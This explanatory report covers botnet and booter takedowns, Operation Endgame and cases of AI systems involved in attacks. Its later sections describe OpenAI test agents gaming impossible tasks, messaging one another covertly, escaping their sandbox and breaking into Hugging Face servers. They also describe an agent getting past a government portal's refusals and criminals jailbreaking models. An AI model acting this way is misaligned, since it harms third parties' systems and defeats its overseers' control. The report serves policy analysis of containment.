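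Conficker gives the best measure of how fast people clean their computers, because its operators stopped interfering early on. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, used Conficker sinkhole logs from February 2009 to September 2014 for 62 countries. They counted IP addresses per hour to limit double counting, divided the counts by the number of broadband subscribers, and fitted a curve to the rise and decline of infections in each country.

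Infections peaked around the end of 2010, nearly two years after defenders had cut the operators off. The worm could spread without instructions from its operators, so it kept copying itself to unpatched computers. In the median country, the number of infected computers then fell by 37% a year, so half were still infected after about a year and a half and a tenth after about five years. The annual decline was more than 50% in the fastest countries and about 23% in the slowest.

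By then several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up national centers to help internet providers warn customers and clean their machines. The researchers found no significant difference between the decline in countries with such a program and the decline in the others (p = 0.54). That test can't rule out a small effect, because only a handful of the 62 countries had a program. Providers may also have ignored Conficker because it was no longer dangerous. Participants in Germany and the Netherlands told the researchers that the centers had passed the Conficker data on to providers.

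Two other factors, a country's level of digital development and its rate of software piracy, explained 78% of the variation in peak infections, after allowing for how many people used a vulnerable version of Windows. Everything else being equal, countries with high piracy had about 5.5 times as many infections per vulnerable user as those with low piracy, perhaps because people with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates.

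Ignoring a harmless infection is risky because the same unpatched machines repeatedly attract criminals. Asghari and colleagues compared six weeks of Conficker logs with those of the GameOver Zeus sinkhole and found that 15% of the GameOver Zeus IP addresses also appeared in the Conficker logs. Comparing the lists day by day, which reduces errors from changing addresses, lowered the overlap to 6%. That is still high, since each botnet had infected only a small share of all computers.

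The Mozi botnet kept running with no apparent operator. Mozi infects routers, video recorders and similar devices, which pass orders and the malware to one another. In late 2023 someone, possibly its creators or the Chinese authorities, sent the devices an update that replaced Mozi with a harmless program. In *MoZombie*, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen measured what was left in 2025. They set up unused internet addresses to answer connection attempts and record the attacks that followed, and asked infected devices for their lists of peers.

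After the update that uninstalled Mozi, one study found an average of about 12,500 infected devices a day. An earlier study had found about 17,000 a day in 2022, before the update. The studies used different methods, so we can't use the difference to work out how many devices the update cleaned. But Mozi was still exploiting the same old flaws in unpatched devices, and new infections were replacing the ones that disappeared. An uninstaller that reaches most devices once may not be enough if the malware spreads by itself.

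### Police action against denial-of-service sites

The most careful measurements of the effects of police action come from a related market, that of booters. A booter is a website that floods a target with traffic for a fee, often $10 to $20 a month. Its customers are mostly unskilled, and many use it to knock opponents out of online games. Booters commonly bounce traffic off badly configured servers, so researchers can count the attacks with honeypots, which are computers set up to look like those servers and record each attack that tries to use them.

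Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters*, published in 2019, modeled the weekly number of attacks from June 2016 to April 2019. The Cambridge-led team estimated how many attacks to expect from the long-term trend and the season, then looked for periods when the real number fell well below that. They found five such periods that matched known events:

| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration |
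|---|---|---|
| The forum HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing in the vDOS booter case, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police take down Webstresser, then the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing in the Mirai botnet case and other events, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| The FBI seizes 15 booter domains and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

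The Webstresser case casts doubt on the view that arrests make a takedown last. Police arrested its alleged administrators in four countries, yet the market recovered within weeks because customers could go elsewhere. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled for a month, probably in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

The researchers identified the dips first and then looked for events to explain them. With about a dozen events to choose from in less than three years, some matches could be coincidence, and Collier and colleagues are themselves cautious about cause and effect. APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020), a second study of the December 2018 seizures, was less encouraging. It found that one seized service was among the million most visited websites within three days, under a domain registered in advance. The seizures did not affect the servers that booters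 bounce traffic off.

The closest thing to a comparison group is the United States during a British advertising campaign. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on Google ads telling people in the UK who searched for booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks, that such attacks were illegal. Attacks on British addresses stopped growing, while those on American addresses grew faster than before. Growth in Britain resumed within months of the campaign's end. The two countries share a language and many of the same forums, so the United States is a reasonable guide to what would have happened in Britain without the ads.

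*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied a larger campaign. In December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, and in May 2023 police seized 13 more. British police also set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered. The researchers worked with the police and hosted the page that the seized domains led to, so they could see who was still trying to visit. They measured attacks using two sets of honeypots, data from the security company Netscout and the booters' own published counts.

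After the December seizures, 25 of the 48 booters came back, half of them within a day. The returning sites attracted 80% to 90% fewer visitors than before, even though their new names closely resembled the old ones. At least two operators gave up openly, offering their source code for sale or looking for freelance programming work. All the booters that police targeted in May returned, typically within two days.

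The number of attacks fell by 20% to 40% after the first wave and recovered within about six weeks. The second wave had no significant effect in any of the four datasets. The 20% to 40% fall is probably an upper limit on the first wave's effect, because attacks often dip around Christmas. Two of the four datasets also showed a significant fall in December 2021, when there was no takedown.

Vu and colleagues suggest that new booters or other attack methods made up the difference. Two services that had survived both waves accounted for more than half of the attacks booters reported. The fake booters drew only about 7,000 visits in two months, but Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* argues that their larger purpose was to make customers wonder whether the next booter belonged to the police.

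### How far the booter results apply to botnets

The results apply best to malware that criminals rent to one another, such as loaders and infostealers. Customers of these services can switch suppliers, as Qakbot's and Lumma's did, and the market recovers faster when larger suppliers survive. The results also confirm that seizing domains alone rarely stops an operator who has a spare domain ready.

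In other respects, the booter results are a poor guide to botnets. A booter loses most of its visitors when it changes its name, because customers have to find its website. Infected computers find a botnet's controller without any help from their owners, so the whole botnet may return at once if the operator regains one working channel. If police send an uninstaller, however, the operator has to infect new victims one by one. The effect of a botnet takedown could therefore be much shorter or much longer than six weeks.

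Many booter customers are teenagers who may not know they are breaking the law, and a warning can change their minds. An advertisement is unlikely to deter a ransomware gang that has already collected millions. Booter operators are also easier to deter, because several live in Britain, the United States or Germany, where police can arrest them.

The markets for booters and botnets also partly overlap. After the December 2018 seizures, Collier and colleagues saw signs that attackers were moving from bounced traffic to botnets that flood the target directly. Their honeypots can't detect direct attacks, so part of the measured fall in attacks may have been a switch to this method.

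### Is the time worth buying?

Police and companies often reply that a takedown doesn't have to be permanent to be useful. While Emotet was down, its operators couldn't sell access to ransomware gangs, and each month of downtime may have spared some companies an attack. The takedown also forced the operators to spend money and recruit help, and it gave customers a reason to distrust them. The booters that returned had far fewer visitors than before, which supports the point about distrust.

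The argument is strongest where police also removed the malware, because the operators then had to rebuild from a small number of infected computers. It is weaker for a takedown that only redirects traffic. At Conficker's median rate of cleanup, owners would clean about 5% of the infected computers in six weeks and about 31% in the 42 weeks that Emotet was down. Other malware may be easier to remove than Conficker, but a short interruption by itself leaves most of the computers infected, so its value depends on what defenders do in that time.

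How much harm a takedown prevents also depends on whether criminals can switch to another service. A ransomware gang that lost Qakbot in August 2023 could buy access through another loader within weeks. To claim that the takedown prevented ransomware harm overall, police would have to show that total attacks fell, or rose more slowly than they otherwise would have.

Police publish counts of seized servers, blocked domains, arrests and frozen money, which measure how much work they did but don't show whether the botnet came back. Microsoft reported disabling 94% of TrickBot's infrastructure, but TrickBot still brought back Emotet. The still unpublished number of computers that downloaded the Qakbot uninstaller would be much more informative.

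Independent studies provide better evidence, but researchers have rarely been able to compare a botnet that police attacked with a similar one they left alone. Such comparisons are hard because a takedown is a single event that affects every country at once, and because police choose the largest targets, which may be about to decline anyway. Comparisons could be easier if police agreed with researchers beforehand on what to measure, as they did with the booters, and kept counting infections by rival malware after the operation. For now, there is good evidence that takedowns interrupt botnets, but the claim that they reduce the total harm from malware rests mostly on the plausible assumption that interrupted criminals do less damage.

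## Why did police move to repeated operations against the same criminal services?

Police designed Operation Endgame, which began its public actions in May 2024, to deal with operators who escape arrest and rebuild. They strike the services that many ransomware gangs share, watch for those that return, and strike again. They also try to make criminals distrust their suppliers. By November 2026 they had carried out five large rounds, two of them against the infostealer StealC. Europol's director, Catherine De Bolle, said the second round showed that police could "adapt and strike again, even as cybercriminals retool and reorganise", according to Securing Industry.

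### Why police target the suppliers

A ransomware gang can buy most of what it needs from loader operators, infostealer sellers and bulletproof hosts. The German federal police (BKA) aim to act at the start of an attack, according to their June 2026 release *Operation Endgame mit weiterem Erfolg*. The six malware families in the first round of Operation Endgame had links to at least 15 ransomware groups, heise online reported, so stopping one supplier could hinder several gangs. The trade also pays well. *Massive ransomware network taken down by ‘Endgame’ international police operation* (Corder, 2024) reports that one suspect earned at least 69 million euros by renting out infrastructure for spreading ransomware.

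At first the campaign covered only loaders and similar tools. The BKA added infostealers in 2025 because more and more of them could also install other malware.

Gangs seem to have replaced Qakbot within weeks in 2023. That is a good reason to target several suppliers at once, as well as their successors, as police did in May 2025.

### The five rounds

The 2024 figures are Eurojust's, as Corder reports them. The 2025 figures come from Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* (2025) and *Authorities continue to protect citizens from cybercriminals during major malware operation* (2025). Europol's 2026 figures come from *Global cyber strike disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC malware networks* and *6.4 million victim datasets secured in international operation against malware networks*, both on the Operation Endgame website. A dash means that these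 announcements give no figure.

| | May 2024 | May 2025 | November 2025 | June 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | IcedID, SystemBC, Bumblebee, Smokeloader, Pikabot, Trickbot | Bumblebee, Latrodectus, Qakbot, DanaBot, HijackLoader, Trickbot, WarmCookie | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | SocGholish, Amadey, StealC | Gootloader, CastleRAT, StealC |
| Countries | 7 | 7 | 10 | 6 (Europol) or 8 (Eurojust) | 9 |
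| Servers | Over 100 | Over 300 | 1,025 | 326 | 235 |
| Domains | Over 2,000 | 650 | 20 | 142 | 257 |
| Arrests or warrants | 4 arrests | 20 warrants | 1 arrest | None announced | None announced |
| Money | – | €3.5 million seized | – | €41 million restricted | – |
| Recovered logins | – | – | Several million | 27 million | 6.4 million |

National police sometimes give different numbers from these. German authorities counted 1,300 domains for May 2024 rather than more than 2,000. Eurojust reported ten countries for November 2025, but that may cover the whole campaign, since it lists authorities from only eight countries as having carried out that round.

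Most of the June 2026 figures can be reconciled, although they look the most confused. IBM's *StealC you later* gives 296 servers and 66 domains for StealC and Amadey, and the Dutch police counted 106 servers and domains for SocGholish. Together these come to 468, the same total as Europol's 326 servers and 142 domains. In RCMP's *Global cyber strike disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC malware networks* (2026), the Canadian police give 36 servers but the same 142 domains, so 36 is probably a misprint for 326. The Dutch police had found 24 million logins when they made their announcement, while Europol gives 27 million.

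Europol's headline for June 2026 describes 41 million euros in cryptocurrency as seized, but the text says only that investigators identified and flagged it. Flagging restricts the coins' use by warning exchanges not to accept them, but doesn't necessarily take them from their owner. The sums announced with the rounds, including earlier seizures that Eurojust reported in May 2025, account for only about 62 million of the more than 270 million euros in the German total.

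The servers listed for each malware family in November 2026 add up to 236, one more than the headline figure. Otto (2026) made a larger error in *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*, attributing the logins to 6.4 million victims. The German authorities counted just over 40,000 victims, or about 160 logins each. Estimates of Gootloader's reach differ far more. The German authorities refer to millions of infected systems, while the US Justice Department reports at least 25,000 computers since 2018 and about $28.8 million in losses.

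### Making criminals distrust one another

The campaign's website presents the rounds as seasons of a television series. The BKA says its short videos address criminals directly, with the message "think about (y)our next move", and ask possible witnesses for tips. In November 2025 police published an AI-generated film mocking the people behind the infostealer Rhadamanthys, according to heise online's *Operation Endgame 3*. They also announced that its main suspect had access to more than 100,000 cryptocurrency wallets belonging to victims. Customers who had paid to steal that data could reasonably wonder whether he was taking it for himself first.

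Seized customer records give criminals a more concrete reason to worry. The operator of Smokeloader, who called himself "Superstar", sold access to infected computers and kept a database of his buyers. Police seized the database in the first round and then traced the buyers. They arrested some or searched their homes, and visited others to talk. Buyers had used the access for ransomware, recording keystrokes, spying through webcams and mining cryptocurrency.

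The distrust this has caused is hard to measure. IBM, writing with the security company Proofpoint in June 2026, expected the operation to damage StealC's reputation and lose it customers, as Endgame's earlier rounds had suggested. The best evidence that exposure can drive customers away comes from Lumma, whose customers left after somebody published details of its alleged operators, but police don't seem to have published them.

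### How companies mapped StealC

StealC went on sale in January 2023. A customer buys an installer, sets up a control panel on a server, and uses the panel to build copies of the malware and store what they steal. Each customer therefore has a separate control server, and police have to find them one by one. IBM and Proofpoint describe how they did it:

1. They collected StealC samples from their own data, from partners and from VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files.
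2. They ran each sample on an isolated test system, where scripts extracted its settings. These included the address of the control panel, an identifier for the build and the encryption keys.
3. They wrote a program that imitated an infected computer, contacted the panels and collected whatever malware the customers were sending out.

In one case StealC installed a small loader, which fetched the ransomware LockBit Black. This pattern led the BKA to include infostealers. The researchers also found a flaw in the control panel, which the operation exploited, according to Help Net Security's *Law enforcement hits StealC and Amadey malware networks* (2026).

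Microsoft used AI to investigate StealC and Amadey, a loader on sale since 2018 that a separate group had developed. Instead of reading through the code by hand, its investigators asked Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, questions about it in ordinary language. IT-Administrator's *Microsoft, Europol und BKA* reports the company's claim that this revealed links between the two in minutes instead of hours or days. The main finding was that StealC and Amadey relied on the same infrastructure.

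This also helped Microsoft's lawyers. The company had previously gone after each tool separately. This time it treated both as one conspiracy under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a US law written for organized crime, and sued several alleged operators and customers together. Microsoft says it cut criminals off from more than 18,000 infected computers, counting only those it identified during the operation. It had linked over 140,000 infected computers to the two programs in the first two weeks of May 2026.

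The evidence for the AI's contribution is thin. It comes from the company that sells Copilot, which gave no error rate and no comparison with analysts working without the tool. Researchers published both an error rate and such a comparison for the program that sorted the Avalanche domains. Neither Europol nor the BKA mentions AI in its release on the June round, and the method IBM describes for finding the servers relied on ordinary scripts. AI probably sped up the comparison of the two programs, but there is no sign that it found servers the investigators would otherwise have missed.

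Help for victims continues after the action day. Germany's BSI has run sinkholes for Operation Endgame since May 2024. In *StealC data available from Operation Endgame S03E04* (2026), DIVD invited security teams to request the stolen logins for their own organizations. The Dutch police advise anyone infected by an infostealer to change every password used on that computer, because a notification may cover only one of them.

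### StealC moves to Virtualine

StealC's operators changed their infrastructure after the June action and resumed business. The BKA and its partners traced the new servers and found that a substantial part of them ran at Virtualine, also called Omegatech, a bulletproof host that served Russian-speaking customers.

TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, found that StealC had paid Virtualine often enough in 2026 to suggest a continuing business relationship, according to TecnoAndroid's *Virtualine, l'FBI sequestra il dominio del bulletproof hosting*. The report doesn't give the months of the payments, so StealC may already have been a customer before June.

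The hosting provider Virtualine advertised on criminal forums that customers could use it for phishing, spam and "all illegal/black hat activities" apart from child abuse material and terrorism. Prosecutors say it knowingly hosted a forum that sold such material, despite warnings from police in three countries. In March 2026 it began selling protection against the kind of pressure that Endgame applies. If police sent an official request about a customer's server, Virtualine would move the server to a different shell company and switch it back on. These details come from Help Net Security's *FBI seizes Virtualine, bulletproof hosting provider that promised to shield criminals* (2026).

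The Justice Department announced on 28 October 2026 that the FBI had seized the domain virtualine.net. Dutch police seized dozens of physical servers from a data center in the province of Limburg, which brought down hundreds of virtual servers that Virtualine rented out. They also obtained data on more than 3,000 customers, according to Cybernews' *International crackdown takes bulletproof hosting provider offline*, and could pursue them as they had pursued Smokeloader's customers. But buyers of bulletproof hosting tend to hide their identities, so records on that many customers may be less useful than they seem.

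Within hours Virtualine posted an open letter on another of its domains, virtualine.org, disputing the allegations and saying that it might take a day or less to rebrand and build a new website. Seizing virtualine.org too would have been an obvious step, since Spamhaus had mentioned it publicly in January. TRM Labs cautioned that customers might still be able to reach the underlying servers, according to Computer Crime Research Center's *FBI Seizes Domain of Bulletproof Hosting Provider Virtualine* (2026). The security company Silent Push found parts of the network still online, but so poorly connected to the rest of the internet that the operator was probably in serious trouble.

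Police acted against StealC again less than two weeks later, from 9 to 11 November. Europol reports that they took down 102 of its servers that week. But the Dutch police, who took down 80 of the 102, say they had been watching continuously for new StealC servers since June, and that 102 was the number taken down "by now". If this is right, much of the November result came from steady work over the preceding months. No agency has published a June figure for StealC alone, so the two rounds cannot show whether it came back smaller.

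### Claims of success

In June 2026, Europol wrote that the action was "severely crippling" the malware's distribution network. That claim was too strong, at least for StealC, which was running on many servers again less than five months later. In November, Europol used the same phrase about a group of targets that again included StealC. The BKA's stated aim of destroying the criminals' business model for good is even more ambitious.

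Police returned to StealC faster than they had to Qakbot, where almost 21 months passed between the FBI's action in August 2023 and the next one in May 2025. A rebuilt service can earn more the longer it runs undisturbed, so shortening the gap should reduce what its operators gain by rebuilding. The size of that reduction is unknown because nobody has published StealC's earnings for the months between the two rounds.

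Police named 19 different malware families across the five rounds, although the German authorities count 17. Three of them, Bumblebee, Trickbot and StealC, were named in two rounds. At least two of the other 16, Latrodectus and DanaBot, resurfaced after the May 2025 round but have not been named in a later one.

Spamhaus's review of the second half of 2025 supports part of the strategy. Arnold praises police for targeting malware used early in an attack, and sees fewer places where criminals can safely host control servers. But the clearest improvements in his figures came from ordinary companies. Active control servers fell by 76% on Huawei's network, 43% on Amazon's and 41% on Google's, which he attributes to better handling of abuse complaints. The number of domains used for control rose almost everywhere. Criminals still wanted as much hosting as before, so he expected them to move to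 other providers and did not foresee a lasting decline.

Arnold's prediction that bulletproof hosts would become more attractive targets as they took in more criminals held up well. In November 2025, Dutch police seized about 250 servers from one such host, CrazyRDP, according to TechRadar's *Bulletproof hosting service shut down in massive police sting*. Arnold named Virtualine among the alternatives for CrazyRDP's customers. By the time police acted against Virtualine nine months later, it was receiving close to a fifth of the illicit money that TRM Labs had traced to bulletproof hosts in 2026.

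The best argument for repeated operations is that each closure pushes criminals toward the remaining hosts, where police can find more of them at once. That depends on police closing hosts faster than new ones open, and Virtualine's boast about rebranding in a day shows how quickly a host can try to return. Police have also announced no arrests of StealC's developers, who can keep selling control panels to customers who lost theirs in June or November.

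## What has been done so far against AI systems involved in attacks?

Criminals have misused commercial AI services in attacks, and AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own using software tools) have broken into computers that nobody told them to attack. In the main cases made public by early December 2026, companies did most of the work to stop the activity, usually on their own computers and without a court order.

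### Criminals using AI services

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that thieves were generating illicit content with stolen API keys, the secret codes that identify customers to an online service. The keys belonged to customers of Azure OpenAI, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. The thieves had collected them from public websites, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. They also built tools to get around the limits on what the models would produce, and sold access to others.

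Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in December 2024, about five months after the discovery, using the same method as in its botnet lawsuits. It filed in the federal court for eastern Virginia, according to Tech Monitor. The court issued a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website the group used. Microsoft redirected the site's traffic to its own sinkhole, ChannelE2E reported. There were no infected computers to protect, so the sinkhole was mainly used to gather evidence about the group and its customers.

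The court unsealed the case in January 2025, and the group's members began to blame one another. Some also posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers, according to The Record. On 27 February, Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) named four alleged developers, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's amended complaint alleges that the Iranian defendant controlled a web page and code repositories for one of the tools, along with stolen keys. The company said it was preparing criminal referrals in the United States and abroad.

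Microsoft probably ended the use of the stolen keys without the lawsuit, since it runs the service and could cancel a stolen key as soon as it found one. It needed the court in order to take over a website that belonged to someone else and to pursue the people behind it. The court's order did not affect the AI models, which continued to serve other customers.

CybersecAsia's *Jailbroken AI deploys and migrates botnet infrastructure in six minutes* (2026) reports that a Russian-speaking criminal used a commercial AI model to run a botnet's control server in 2026. It adds that the criminal could rebuild the server from three small text files, so a takedown would not have stopped the operation for long.

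### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, and OpenAI ran it without the safeguards that block such work in its public products. The agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they could not reach the internet or one another.

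Some agents had received tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they began looking for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for other agents in a shared software store, and later that they could reach the internet through it. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, went to OpenAI to study the agents' behavior. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which seems to have been aimed mainly at finding out how the test's automatic scoring worked.

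Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to agents scanning its research network. Staff trace the activity to ExploitGym and let the test continue. |
| 5 to 7 July | OpenAI takes the compromised software store offline, rebuilds it and resumes its cyber tests. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again. |
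| 11 July | Agents run their first commands on Hugging Face's servers. |
| 12 July | Agents gain administrator access to several groups of servers. Many of the agents' runs end. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose AI was behind it. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected its data. |
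| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the ExploitGym runs. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its agents' role. |
| 23 to 29 July | OpenAI shuts down the models involved in research and locks away the main one. |

### Who stopped the agents?

Hugging Face ended the break-in about two days after the agents ran their first command on its servers. The 13 July date comes from Dubach, who draws on the company's timeline. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company closed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen passwords and keys. Because the machines were its own, it needed nobody's permission to do this.

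The company used AI to detect the attack and to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own computers. The company estimates that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face may have been only partly responsible for ending the attack. Many of the agents' runs terminated early on 12 July, the day before the company cut them off, and the attack then wound down. Wijk and colleagues do not know why the runs terminated. Some agents were still copying the company's source code early on 13 July, so its response did matter, but it is hard to tell how long the attack would have continued without it.

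The attack on Hugging Face ended six days before OpenAI began shutting down the test, so OpenAI did not stop it. At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about agents breaking into its own systems, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. They then found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored on another company's platform. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack and had seen the same storage account in its own investigation.

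Over the following days OpenAI's containment went through these steps:

1. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that they had used for messages.
2. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running at all and initially cut the research environment's outgoing connections.
3. It arranged for the removal of the agents' publicly accessible files from the other company's platform.
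4. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work using the family of research models that had driven the attack, and it locked down their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives.
5. On 29 July it shut down one more version from the same family, which it had overlooked because the version was handling little traffic.

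OpenAI took nine days after identifying its role to shut down the last known version, even though every copy was on computers it controlled. It acted on its authority as owner, and no police force or court is known to have ordered any of these steps.

OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. On 27 June, when it first traced suspicious activity to the test, on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. A week later the agents' work overloaded the software store, and OpenAI discovered only then how much control the agents had over it. It repaired the store and resumed testing on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings.

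The evidence about the response is weaker than the evidence about the attack, because the details of OpenAI's containment come mostly from OpenAI itself. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and collected about 1,300 records of individual runs, but they had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of them. OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were outside their remit. OpenAI says that the security company CrowdStrike, which carried out the Sality operation weeks later, helped validate its main findings, but OpenAI's side had hired CrowdStrike. Hugging Face's disclosure independently supports the account up to 16 July.

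### Could anyone at OpenAI face charges?

Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. After OpenAI came forward, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

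The security expert Bruce Schneier asked on 3 August why prosecutors weren't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) compares the case to the Morris worm, which disabled thousands of computers after the graduate student Robert Morris released it in 1988. Morris had not meant to cause damage either, but a court still convicted him.

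The comparison is weak on intent. Morris deliberately released his program onto the internet, and the appeals court upheld his conviction because he had intended to enter other people's computers, whether or not he intended the damage. OpenAI's staff meant to keep the agents in a sandbox. The ignored warnings might support a claim that OpenAI was reckless, but the law generally also requires that somebody intended the unauthorized access. It was not written for cases where an agent chooses to break in and no person intended it.

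### The Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI's agents had also entered a government website in June, and nobody noticed for almost two months. An internal agent researching public medical spending turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent found a way around the refusal. It obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

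The best record of what followed is almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to reconstruct the sequence:

- **19 June.** The agent enters the portal at around 4 or 5 a.m. in eastern Australia. This is why some accounts date the access to 18 June, which it still was in the United States.
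- **12 August.** By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, which it found while reviewing past agent activity after the Hugging Face attack.
- **10 September.** OpenAI emails Services Australia at an address meant for tips from the public.
- **11 September.** Staff first see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September.** The agency confirms the security flaw.
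- **19 September.** The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials have now heard about the incident, nine days after the email.

The public learned of the break-in on 24 September, more than three months after it happened. Most of that time passed before OpenAI reported the incident, which it took 54 days to find and another 29 to report. It had no legal duty to report it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the wait, but also told the investigators to find out why government systems had failed to detect the agent.

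Nobody stopped the agent while it was in the portal. OpenAI wrote in an email that its review had found no sign of lasting access, so by September only the website still needed repair. Services Australia repaired it on its own authority, and the minister responsible asked for the data to be moved to a newer government platform. OpenAI had offered to brief Services Australia's security staff and supply evidence.

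Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said that the agent's contact with three other Australian government websites appeared "entirely normal", but the documents released later indicate that it first tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. In both accounts, it obtained only public information there.

The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that it had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The same article says that the agent broke no current law, but the police's reason for not investigating doesn't establish that. The government, as the victim, could have made a report itself.

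In November the Australian government instead accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered. It plans to introduce legislation in 2027 that would create a regulator able to penalize AI companies, require incidents to be reported within a fixed time, and possibly make it a crime to fail to prevent a model from causing such harm. OpenAI and Anthropic had both told parliament they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

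### Police and AI systems

Police don't seem to have seized an AI system or obtained a warrant against one in any case that had made the news by early December 2026. Unreported cases may exist, because courts often seal warrants and civil orders tend to attract little coverage.

Police have acted on information from an AI company, but against a user rather than an AI system. In November 2026 a South Korean man told Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that he would blow up the company's headquarters, apparently in jest after its answers frustrated him. Anthropic passed his message and user information to the FBI, which contacted the South Korean police, according to The Straits Times' *Police raid South Korean man’s home over threat to Claude AI chatbot*. Officers went to his home on 2 December, found nothing dangerous and closed the case.

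## Which takedown methods would work against an uncontrolled AI system?

OpenAI could stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face because every known copy of the model ran on OpenAI's computers. An uncontrolled AI system is one that its developer or operator does not control and cannot readily stop. Such a system could also run in rented cloud accounts, on hacked computers, or from openly published weights, which anyone can download. Police would have different tools in each situation.

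Botnet takedowns mostly work by cutting infected computers off from the people who send them orders. An AI agent can decide its next step itself, so it might continue an attack after losing contact with whoever started it. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, warn that AI-powered malware could operate inside a victim's network with little or no contact with a control server. But a capable AI system needs far more computing power than ordinary malware does. Large models require expensive chips and a lot of memory, so they can run only on certain machines, all of which have owners.

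Nobody has tried most of the combinations in this table, so the entries are judgments based on the botnet record and on how AI models run.

| Tool | Developer's own servers | Rented cloud accounts | Hacked computers | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server seizure | Works, but the developer can act sooner | Works if the host cooperates, until the system rents elsewhere | Impractical, because the machines belong to many victims | Works only on machines police can find |
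| Domain seizure | Cuts off customers and leaves the model running | Works only if copies find one another by domain name | Works only if copies find one another by domain name | Closes a download site, but existing copies remain |
| Sinkhole | Unnecessary | Reveals copies that report to a fixed address | Reveals such copies, and disables those that need orders | Little use, because separate copies report to nobody |
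| Uninstaller | Unnecessary | Unnecessary, because the host can delete the account | Works if police have the keys or find a flaw | No common channel for sending it |
| Payment seizure | Slow, because it affects the company before the program | Strong, because unpaid accounts close | Weak, because victims pay the bills | Weak, unless the copy rents its servers |
| Arrest | Helps only if somebody refuses to switch the system off | Helps if a person pays for the accounts | Helps if a person directs the system | Stops one user at a time |

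### On the developer's own servers

A developer can switch off its own machines without a court order. In July 2026, OpenAI had trouble finding out what to switch off, and it overlooked one version for days. A complete list of running models and the people allowed to stop them would probably have helped more than any police power.

Police would matter if a developer refused to act or its managers disagreed about the danger. They could seize the servers with a warrant, but that could also cut off unrelated customers. Cutting grid power would not immediately stop a large data center, because such sites have batteries and generators. An order requiring the company's staff to shut the system down would be quicker and do less damage. Seizing the developer's domain names would keep customers from reaching the model, but the model's agents could still connect outward.

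### In rented cloud accounts

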